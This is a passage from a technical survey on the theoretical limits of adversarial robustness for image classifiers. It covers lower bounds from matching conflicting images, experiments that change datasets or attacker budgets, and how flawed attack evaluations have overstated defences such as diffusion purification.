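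The networks fell short of the limit, and the gap widened as the attacker's budget grew. Adversarial training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and only 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet an attacker needs a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to force a robust error of 50%.

So training failed earliest on the dataset whose classes were farthest apart. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image, and distances tend to grow with the number of values. But within CIFAR-10, conflicts between images can't explain the gap between the network and the limit.

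With the ℓ∞ norm, the two classes were so well separated in all three datasets that the bound said little about realistic attacks.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the limit also depends on whether the attacker can move several images to the same point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the matching method to this case.

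Suppose a sample contains one cat, one dog and one horse, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture. If the attacker can also turn all three into the same picture, a classifier can do no better than guess there, and the lowest robust error is two thirds. If no picture is common to all three, a classifier that may answer at random can choose evenly between the two possible animals at each shared picture and be right half the time. A classifier with fixed answers can still protect only one of the three images.

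The general method assigns each image a probability q of being classified correctly under attack. For any group of images from different classes that the attacker can turn into the same picture, these probabilities can total at most 1. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, gives the values of q with the highest average. One minus this average is exactly the lowest error rate under attack that is possible on the sample, if classifiers may randomize their answers.

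Dai and colleagues computed the limit for 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At one ℓ2 budget, the limit was close to zero, but an adversarially trained network still had a robust error of about 60% on the training data, compared with 67% for always giving the same answer. The gap between the network's error and the limit was much larger than earlier work had found for two classes. Larger networks helped only a little at small budgets and not at all at bigger ones.

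The exact calculation required too much computation for the full training sets with all ten classes, so the researchers computed lower bounds on the limit by considering only conflicts between two, three or four images. Including groups of three or four made almost no difference at small budgets. At an ℓ2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, there were 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the bound. A separate upper bound was also close to the lower bounds at small budgets, so the estimate for these training images is fairly precise.

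Dai and colleagues also compared the limit with the best networks that came with a mathematical guarantee of their robustness:

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Robust error the best network could guarantee | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

The guarantees are conservative, so the networks may be more robust than the middle column indicates. Neither standard attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image by more than 1.74 in ℓ2 distance, so the estimated limit on the training images is zero against both.

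These calculations bound the error rate, but networks are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the corresponding limits for cross-entropy and other losses. If an attacker makes three equally common classes indistinguishable, the lowest possible error rate is 0.67, but the lowest possible cross-entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. A bound on the error rate is still a valid lower bound on cross-entropy, but it is too low.

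García Trillos and García Trillos tried their method on the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. They too found that restricting the calculation to conflicts between two or three classes changed little at small budgets. The test used only 50 images per digit, and at large ℓ∞ budgets the solver did not finish the cross-entropy calculation. Their result can be used to check how far a network's training loss is from the optimum, but it doesn't change the estimated limit on robust error.

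### A robust classifier built from the gap

A zero limit on the training images means hardly any two images from different classes are within twice the budget of each other. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2.0, this is an ℓ2 gap of about 4. If the same gap separates the classes across all images that could occur, a perfectly robust classifier exists.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives the construction for two classes that are at least 2r apart. Let d₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible member of the positive class and d₋(x) the distance to the nearest possible member of the negative class. The classifier answers with the sign of

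f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2r,

which means that it picks the nearer class. On a positive input, d₊ is zero and d₋ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. A change of size s can alter each distance by at most s and therefore f by at most s/r. Any attack smaller than r leaves f positive.

This classifier is a special case of the one that Pal and colleagues used, but its score changes gradually with the input. A classifier can therefore be both smooth and accurate when the classes are separated.

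The construction requires the distance to every image a class could contain, but in practice we only have the training images. With only these, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. This rule is perfectly robust on the CIFAR-10 training set at the standard budgets if the gap holds. But on raw pixels it mislabels more than half of the test images, even without an attack. A gap between training images therefore shows that a classifier can fit those images robustly, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would perform on other images.

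### Why samples make classes look farther apart

Matching tends to underestimate the limit, whatever the data, because it computes the limit from a sample. On a random sample, the best possible classifier for the full distribution has a robust error that equals the true limit on average. The best classifier for that particular sample does at least as well on it, because it can adapt to the sample's images, so the computed limit is on average no higher than the true one.

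In high dimensions, the matching method's estimate can be far below the true limit. If two classes are both spread evenly over the cube with 3,072 dimensions, the true limit is 50% even without an attacker. But if we draw 2,000 points from each class and match them, even the closest of the four million pairs will be roughly 21 apart. The matching method would therefore give a limit of zero for every ℓ2 budget up to about 10, twenty times the standard budget.

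Photographs are much less scattered than this, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. But far more photographs of cats and horses are possible than any dataset contains, so the most similar cat and horse in a sample of 4,000 are unlikely to be the most similar pair possible.

In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) took the classifier that is optimal against attacks on n samples and bounded how much worse it does on the full distribution than the best possible classifier. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, this bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many samples. That is about a billion times as many if the data really vary in only 30 dimensions, and for 3,072 dimensions the factor has 925 digits.

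The bound guarantees only a maximum error, so the real error may shrink faster. It also doesn't apply directly to an attacker with a fixed cap on the size of the change. Kim and Kwon instead assumed a penalty that rises smoothly with the size of the change, because the limit on robustness can jump under a fixed cap.

In one example, three equally common classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1. The attacker can move all three to (0, 0), which gives a limit of two thirds. If the third point moves even slightly to the left, the attacker can no longer bring it together with either of the others, and the limit drops to one third. Slight shifts in the data can lower the limit abruptly but can't raise it abruptly.

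Small samples affect the half-space estimates much less. A half-space is too simple to fit individual images closely, and Prescott and colleagues measured its expansion on images they had not used to choose it. On the Gaussian test data, their estimate came within one percentage point of the true value with about 1,000 samples.

### The estimates and the leaderboard

The table compares the CIFAR-10 estimates with the network that led RobustBench in April 2026.

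| Source | Attacker | Applies to | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | classifiers with about 6% clean error | 18.1% |
| Prescott and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | classifiers with about 5% clean error | 6.3% |
| Zhang and Evans | ℓ∞ 8/255 | classifiers with 8% clean error and ambiguous mistakes | about 18% |
| Dai and colleagues | ℓ2 up to 2.0 | the training images | 0% |
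| Leading network | ℓ∞ 8/255 | itself, with 6.3% clean error | at least 26.3% (measured) |

The first figure is out of date, since Prescott and colleagues found a much better region for nearly the same clean error. The newer network has a lower robust error than the 29.2% that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated for classifiers as inaccurate as the 2017 one. The two results are consistent because the newer network makes only half as many mistakes on clean images.

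Zhang and Evans's estimate is the closest to the measured scores because it accounts for the kind of mistakes networks make. Since their paper, the best robust accuracy has risen from 66% to 73.7%, about halfway to their limit of 82%. The leading network's clean error is now below 8%, so its limit should be slightly higher.

The estimates of 6.3% and 0% are far below the networks' results because both allow classifiers that nobody knows how to train. For the half-space estimate, the classifier has to correctly label every image outside the error region. For the matching estimate, it only has to label the training images, whereas the leaderboard uses test images.

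The gap between training and test images in the network of Schmidt and colleagues showed that this second difference is large. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, most of that network's robust error was a failure to generalize. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data. At larger ℓ2 budgets, however, Dai and colleagues' networks could not fit even the training images, and the researchers did not determine whether the networks or the training method caused this.

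It is unclear how much of the leading network's 26.3% error is unavoidable. The half-space estimate suggests that concentration of measure contributes very little. The matching estimate of zero is weaker evidence, because it misses conflicts involving images outside the sample. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. If any of these images could also occur as a real photograph of another class, the true limit is above zero, even though no such conflict appears among the training images.

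## Experiments that change the data

Networks are far more robust on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although the matching estimates put the lower limit on error at zero for both training sets at moderate ℓ2 budgets. The two datasets differ in pixel count, image complexity, brightness distribution and the distance between classes, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters. Researchers have therefore altered a dataset step by step and retrained networks on each version.

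Even experiments that change the data rarely isolate one property. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on data and robustness and found that most analyze a single property, although the properties are hard to vary independently. For example, reducing the number of dimensions also leaves fewer features that distinguish the classes. Another difficulty is that class separation has no standard measure.

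### Enlarging images without adding detail

Shafahi and colleagues isolated dimension by replacing every MNIST pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit grows from 784 values to 3,136 but contains no new information. Their fifth theorem states that the robustness limit at an ℓ2 budget of ε on the original digits equals the limit at a budget of bε on the enlarged ones. The proof turns each kind of classifier into the other:

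1. Take any classifier for large images and use it on small ones by enlarging each input first. A change of length ε to the small image then appears b² times in the large one, so its length becomes bε. The combined classifier at budget ε is therefore at least as robust as the original one at budget bε.
2. Take any classifier for small images and use it on large ones by averaging each block first. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so a change of length bε shrinks to at most ε. The combined classifier at budget bε is at least as robust as the original one at budget ε.

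The two limits are therefore equal. The same steps work for other norms if the budget stays the same in ℓ∞ and is multiplied by b² in ℓ1.

Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem closely. Their curve of errors against budget was twice as wide for 56×56 digits as for 28×28 digits, and its width doubled again for 112×112. Ordinary networks instead became much easier to fool as the digits grew. The limit had not moved, so this must be a shortfall in training.

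This doubling led Shafahi and colleagues to suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the limit. But a network that always tolerated only half the achievable change would show it too. When Bhagoji and colleagues matched 3s with 7s, adversarially trained networks fell short of the limit.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explained why ordinary networks become more vulnerable as the number of inputs, d, grows. A network's initial weights are random, with a typical size proportional to 1/√d, which keeps the signal strength steady from layer to layer. An ℓ∞ attacker can make the small effects of changing all d inputs add up, so the total effect grows like d/√d = √d. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies d by 64 and should make the attack eight times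 as effective.

They enlarged CIFAR-10 in this way and found that the √d growth persisted after ordinary training. Stronger adversarial training flattened the growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. Networks for all four image sizes achieved about the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved a related theorem, in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, about data that vary in only a few directions within a much larger space. Under the theorem, two-layer networks trained in the ordinary way to convergence become easier to fool as the number of unused directions grows, and the change an ℓ∞ attacker needs approaches zero. The training data leave the network's behaviour in those directions largely unconstrained. A classifier that discarded the unused directions would not have this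 weakness, so this too is a result about training.

### Whether complexity explains the difference

Shafahi and colleagues found networks trained on CIFAR-10 far easier to fool than networks trained on 56×56-pixel digits, with or without adversarial training. The two datasets have nearly the same dimension (3,072 values per CIFAR-10 image and 3,136 per digit), and both have ten classes. They concluded that complexity matters more than dimension. In their account, complex images are more spread out, which lowers their peak density U_c and worsens their robustness limit.

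The comparison rules out dimension as the main cause, but it doesn't show that complexity is, because the datasets also differ in other ways. U_c doesn't determine the limit either, because the two ways of halving the cube, by one pixel and by total brightness, had the same U_c but very different robust errors.

It isn't settled whether MNIST or CIFAR-10 is more complex. Haldar and colleagues compared three estimates of the number of directions in which images vary locally. Two methods gave 13 and 15 for MNIST and 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10, but the third, based on local principal components, gave 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10.

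In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) tested whether robustness depends on the task when the images are of the same kind. They averaged each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. They trained 20 networks of each of three designs and measured how much of their clean accuracy the networks kept under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.3. After the first round of training, the digit networks were consistently more robust than the object networks. Both groups saw the same kind of image, so a measure of the images alone can't explain robustness.

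The pictures mattered too, since networks that read digits from the blended images were less robust than ordinary MNIST networks. This is partly because blending halves the digit's contrast, which makes the same attack twice as strong relative to the digit. Even if a classifier could subtract the photograph exactly, restoring the digit to full contrast would double the attack's change. The limit for reading blended digits at a budget of ε is therefore at least the MNIST limit at 2ε.

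These results come from a weak, one-step attack on networks without adversarial training. They show that both the task and the images affect how fragile such networks are, but give little information about the limit of adversarial robustness.

### Changing only the brightness values

MNIST is nearly black and white, unlike CIFAR-10. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, moved each dataset towards the other. They blurred the edges of MNIST digits with filters of increasing width, and pushed CIFAR-10 values x towards 0 or 1 with the formula

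x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

A saturation level p of 2 leaves the original image unchanged, and an infinite p turns every value into 0 or 1. The researchers trained and tested new networks on each version, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
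|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, blurred with width 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

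At level 8, the pictures still show the same cats and ships, and ordinary networks lost less than two points of clean accuracy. But the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose by 35 points.

For the fully rounded images, as for Schmidt and colleagues' two-valued data, rounding undoes the attack, so the limit equals the lowest possible clean error. Consistent with this, the trained networks had almost the same clean and robust accuracy.

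For the intermediate levels, saturation stretches some brightness differences and shrinks others. At level 8, the values 0.50 and 0.51 end up 0.19 apart, while the distance between 0.95 and 1 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.013. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could easily erase the first difference in the original image but can't after saturation. As long as the formula is reversible, attacking the saturated image is the same as attacking the original with a separate budget for each brightness value. The experiment therefore changes the metric as much as the data, and the two factors can't be fully separated. (A defender gains no such benefit by saturating an image after the attack, since the attacker's change is stretched as well.)

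Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that fully rounded CIFAR-10 images leave the attacker less room, because pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. The region open to the attacker is about 2^2,988 times smaller for these images than for the originals. But when the researchers let the attacker go outside the range from 0 to 1, robust accuracy on the rounded images dropped only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

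The other possible explanation was the distance between classes, which tended to rise with robust accuracy. To test this, the researchers reduced the contrast of the original and rounded MNIST digits until their average ℓ2 distance between classes matched that of digits blurred with width 5. Robust accuracy still differed, at 89.6% for the blurred digits, 94.9% for the original ones and 98.5% for the rounded ones.

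ℓ2 distance poorly predicts whether an ℓ∞ attack will succeed here. The shrunken rounded digits contain only the values 0.105 and 0.895, so a change of 0.3 can't move a pixel past the midpoint, and rounding still undoes the attack.

Models can be more robust on a dataset that is harder to classify. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 65.3%. Reducing the same pictures to black-and-white outlines lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3% but raised robust accuracy to 86.6%.

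It is unclear how much of the CIFAR-10 effect comes from a change in the limit. On the original images, the adversarially trained network classified 90.3% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.2% of attacked test images. At level 8, the figures were 99.8% and 78.1%. Most of the gain on test images therefore came from better generalization from the training images. Test results on the CIFAR-10 versions also kept improving as the training set grew, which fits the earlier finding that robust learning can need more examples.

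### Real photographs at four resolutions

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, whereas a photograph taken at higher resolution does contain more. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets:

- **VegSeed:** 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- **Food-30:** 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
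- **ResynthDB:** 17,411 AI-generated pictures, which the network must attribute to one of ten image generators.

The researchers trained 16 networks for each dataset and resolution, 192 in total. They combined each of four designs with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or removal of noise from the input. An attack then altered each correctly classified image by increasing amounts until the network's label for it changed. The researchers recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of these images.

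For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell by a factor of 5.6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 22 on ResynthDB as resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The table converts it into a typical change per value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and a total ℓ2 length. The ℓ2 length is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of values.

| Dataset and measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
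|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, per value | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| VegSeed, total length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, per value | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Food-30, total length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB, per value | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| ResynthDB, total length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The trend depends on the normalization. Measured per value, the networks become easier to fool on all three datasets. Measured by total length, they become harder to fool on Food-30. On the other two datasets, the 400-pixel networks also tolerate a greater total length than the 64-pixel ones, but the increase is not steady. An ordinary ResNet-50 did not follow this pattern on ResynthDB, where the total length needed to fool it fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

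The change per value is the fairer measure, because enlarging an image by copying pixels leaves the limit unchanged on that scale. But on that scale, higher resolution can't make the limit worse. The averaging step in the proof of the fifth theorem also works for real photographs. Any classifier for small images can classify large ones if it first averages each block of pixels, and averaging never increases the mean squared change.

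The growing fragility per value therefore comes from training that falls short of what is possible. With an averaging step in front of it, the best VegSeed network for 64-pixel images would classify 256-pixel images and withstand about nine times the mean squared change that fools the best network trained at 256 pixels. It might make more mistakes on clean images, since the networks for small images were usually less accurate. The calculation is also approximate, because the researchers shrank their images by bilinear interpolation, which doesn't weight all pixels exactly equally.

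The training method may have contributed to the trend. During adversarial training, the attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, the networks trained only on changes of length 2 or less. That limit allows about a sixth as much change per value at 400 pixels as at 64.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training at each image resolution, using about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 merged classes. With suitable training, networks trained at 256 pixels a side achieved much better trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability than networks trained on shrunken copies.

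### How small the image classes are

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimated how localized each class is. They drew a box around all images of a class, with sides along the directions in which the images vary, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n,

where n is the number of values. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. A box with a λ of 0.80 has the volume of a cube with sides of 0.45, and a λ of 2.91 corresponds to sides of 0.054. The other two datasets showed the same rise.

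The box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. A 96 × 96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions, but VegSeed has only 300 images per class. The researchers therefore made 100 altered copies of each image by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They described this as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. The copies can't show how the class varies beyond the 300 originals, so the true class may need a much larger box.

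With only 30,000 images in 27,648 dimensions, chance also makes the box too thin in some directions. Even for 30,000 independent Gaussian samples, this effect would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels but only about 0.03 at 32 pixels. Part of the rise in λ with resolution is therefore an artefact of the limited sample.

These problems do not change the finding that the impossibility theorem for the cube guarantees nothing here. At the measured attack sizes, the theorem would give a guarantee only if λ were around 0.002 or less, and the estimates are hundreds of times higher.

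But a high λ is not evidence that a robust classifier exists. Much of it comes from the similarity between neighbouring pixels, which is common to all photographs. At 96 pixels, the λ of the whole VegSeed dataset was already 2.31. Enlarging images by copying pixels would make λ infinite without changing the limit. λ also doesn't account for the distance between classes.

### Forcing a chosen wrong label

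In a targeted attack, the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem for the cube to this case. If every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker needs at most √(ln(1/V₀)/π) more ℓ2 length than in the untargeted guarantee. For 15 labels of equal volume, this addition is 0.93 at any resolution, so the extra change per value approaches zero as the images grow.

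On VegSeed, the average targeted attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, while on ResynthDB it dipped and then rose to 3.9. The average targeted change was therefore between one and a half and two times as long as the untargeted one at these two sizes. For the hardest target label on VegSeed, the change was 2.5 times as long as the untargeted one at 64 pixels and 1.8 times at 400.

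This is a practical warning about trained networks, but it only weakly supports the theorem. The theorem assumes a bounded peak density, which the localization estimates contradict. The additional length on Food-30 also grew from 1.7 to 3.2, whereas the theorem allows only a constant amount.

### From trained networks to all classifiers

Proving that a trained network is robust can show that the limit is low. Ding and colleagues did this for MNIST digits with pixels rounded to 0 or 1. They trained a network using a method that checks mathematically whether any allowed change to an image could alter the network's answer, and achieved a guaranteed robust error of 3.00% on the test images. The limit for these digits can't be higher than that, apart from sampling error.

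The same method guaranteed only 37.7% on the original digits. Their limit isn't necessarily higher, since another network had a robust error of 4.9% under attack. The 192 fragile networks don't put a lower bound on the limit either.

An argument that compares the limits of two datasets must cover every classifier, for example by converting each classifier for one dataset into a classifier for the other. A conversion that uses averaging shows that higher resolution alone can't raise the limit when the attacker can change each value by a fixed amount. No such argument exists yet for complexity, so the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks could still come largely from training.

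## Experiments and theorems that change the attacker

The effect of a stronger attacker depends on what makes it stronger. Allowing the attacker to make more changes can raise the robustness limit. Searching the permitted changes more effectively does not change the limit and only corrects the score of a particular network. Giving the attacker more knowledge of the classifier or more computing power can have either effect, depending on the problem.

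### Larger sets of allowed changes

An attacker who may change each value in an image by up to 8/255 can make every change allowed to an attacker limited to 4/255, as well as larger ones. Bhagoji and colleagues call one attacker stronger than another if, for every input x, the first attacker's set of allowed replacements contains the second's.

When the attacker's budget grows, the limit can only stay the same or get worse. The classifier with the lowest robust error at 8/255 has no higher error at 4/255, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The limit at 4/255 therefore cannot exceed the limit at 8/255. The two can be equal, as for dataset B in the Gaussian model, where a budget of 0.2 had already erased the difference between the classes.

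Many pairs of attackers cannot be ordered this way. The two standard CIFAR-10 budgets each allow changes that the other forbids, and an attacker who rotates the picture is not comparable with either. But at the same ε, every change allowed under ℓ1 is also allowed under ℓ2, and every change allowed under ℓ2 is also allowed under ℓ∞. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) concluded that any classifier's robust error at a given ε is lowest for ℓ1 and highest for ℓ∞.

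In the other direction, rescaling places the limit for the standard ℓ2 attacker, whose budget is 0.5, between the limits for two ℓ∞ budgets. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.009 (2.3/255) uses the whole ℓ2 budget, and no change within that budget can move a single value by more than 0.5. The ℓ2 limit therefore lies between the limits for ℓ∞ budgets of 0.009 and 0.5. That range is too wide to be of much use, and it includes the standard ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

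### Why one budget can reverse a ranking

A robustness curve plots a classifier's robust accuracy, or its robust error, against the budget. Göpfert and colleagues proposed it because a single score depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of budget.

Two classifiers' robust error curves can cross even on the ten inputs from the first section, which lie on a line with red at 0 to 4 and blue at 5 to 9. A classifier that switches from red to blue at 4.5 has a robust error of 20% at a budget of 0.6, 40% at 1.6 and 60% at 2.6. A classifier that always answers "red" has a robust error of 50% at every budget, so it is the more robust of the two at 2.6. The limit at each budget is the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve there, which is 10%, 30% and 50% for these three budgets. Different classifiers can reach the limit at different budgets.

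In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found such crossings among small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained and published. The table gives the networks' robust errors under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
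| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

The adversarially trained network is the best at a budget of 1/255 but the worst of the four robust networks at 8/255. Both budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10, which goes up to 10/255, yet 12 of the 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues checked reported results for only one budget. They also noticed that the curves of some MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks changed slope at about the budget used in training. Training may have done little more than push the decision boundary just beyond the tested distance.

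Some of the impossibility theorems predict that accuracy drops sharply once the attacker's budget passes a critical value. For a Gaussian class with standard deviation σ in every direction, the drop is slowest when the misclassified region is a half-space, because half-spaces expand least among sets of equal probability. If a classifier gets 1% of the class wrong, an ℓ2 attacker can therefore raise its error to at least 9% with a budget of σ, 37% with 2σ, 75% with 3σ and 95% with 4σ. Nearly all of the drop happens within a range of about 3σ, which is small compared with the typical distance of 78σ between two random members of the class in 3,072 dimensions.

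Such theorems provide little information about budgets below the critical one. Bhagoji and colleagues described their matching method as having an advantage here, because it gives a bound at any budget. The sharp rise in error at the critical budget also depends on concentration of measure, and the half-space estimates suggest that CIFAR-10 images have little of it under the ℓ∞ norm. In the table, the errors of the robustly trained networks rise fairly gradually as the budget grows.

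### Better searches for the same changes

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget can give very different estimates of a network's robustness. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a CIFAR-100 network at 8/255 with two versions of PGD. The network's accuracy was 56.48% under the version that adjusts its step size and 45.02% under the version with a fixed step, so the higher figure overstated its robustness by at least 11 points. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the adjustable step gave the lower accuracy, 58.38% compared with 59.61% for the fixed step.

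More steps would often not have helped. When fixed-step PGD fails on an image, it frequently returns to a point it has already visited and then repeats the same loop. When it succeeds, it usually does so quickly, with a median of two or three steps for each of the 12 networks that Doldo and colleagues tested. Similarly, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that leaving out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cutting the steps from 100 to 40 raised the measured accuracies by only about half a percentage point.

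The large errors have mostly come from defences that obstruct the search. PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the network's loss. A defence can make that gradient vanish, change erratically or point the wrong way while the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. With searches that worked around it, they circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the budgets for which the defences claimed robustness. The six, tested on their own, kept accuracies between 0% and 9%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not depend on the effect, kept 47%.

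Comparing attackers can reveal such failures. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, so if the less informed attack succeeds more often, the informed search must have failed. Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or a success rate that does not rise when larger changes to the image are allowed. With no limit on the change, an attack should succeed on every image, unless the classifier gives all possible images the same label.

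Developers of defences responded by testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

In 2024 a defence that combines a network's internal layers at several noisy resolutions had a reported accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced it to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The 11% comes from a corrected attack. An earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that made the changes ten times larger than the budget allowed, so it in effect tested a more powerful attacker, whose success does not refute a claim about the original budget.

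Another defence, diffusion purification, adds noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The table shows how the measured robust accuracy of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 has changed.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, with approximate gradients | 70.64% |
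| First re-evaluation | 46.84% |
| Another re-evaluation | 45.83% |
| Exact gradients, 2026 | 42.75% |
| Random noise held fixed | 16.8% |

The 42.75% comes from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026). An exact gradient has to pass back through every purification step, and storing all the steps takes too much memory, so the original evaluation used an approximation. Du and colleagues stored only the intermediate images and recomputed the rest as needed, which takes more time but makes exact gradients practical. They also averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications of each image to reduce the effect of chance on the score.

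The drop from 42.75% to 16.8% may reflect a more knowledgeable attacker as well as a better search. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites the 16.8% from an evaluation that controlled the defence's random noise. When the noise is fixed and known, the attacker can tailor the altered image to it, instead of needing one that works against most of the noise the defence might add. This can only make the attack more successful.

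Liu and Wei count robustness as genuine only if it remains when the noise is fixed, and they attribute the rest to the difficulty of finding good attack directions. They found that the random noise affects the purified image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input do. But if an attacker cannot predict the noise, some of the extra robustness could be real. Nobody has shown how much of it an attacker who doesn't know the noise could remove with a better search.

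Changing even one setting of an attack can change measured robustness by several points. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which uses a detector to recognize attacked images. The researchers attacked the defence, varying how much effort went into evading the detector. Robust accuracy was 39.6% with no such effort, 27.2% with a little and 34.7% with ten times as much. The lowest figure is the most informative, because the defence's true robustness can be no higher than its accuracy under the strongest attack.

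Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, trace many unreliable results to unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and they offer a benchmark that ranks attack implementations under equal conditions. A mathematical certificate avoids this problem. It covers every allowed change to a specific input, whereas a score under attack covers only the changes the attack tried, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains.

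Better searches don't affect the matching estimates of the limit either, since those depend only on distances between images. A stronger attack on the leading CIFAR-10 network would raise its known robust error above 26.3% but leave the estimated limit unchanged, so the whole increase would count as training shortfall.

### Attackers who cannot see the classifier

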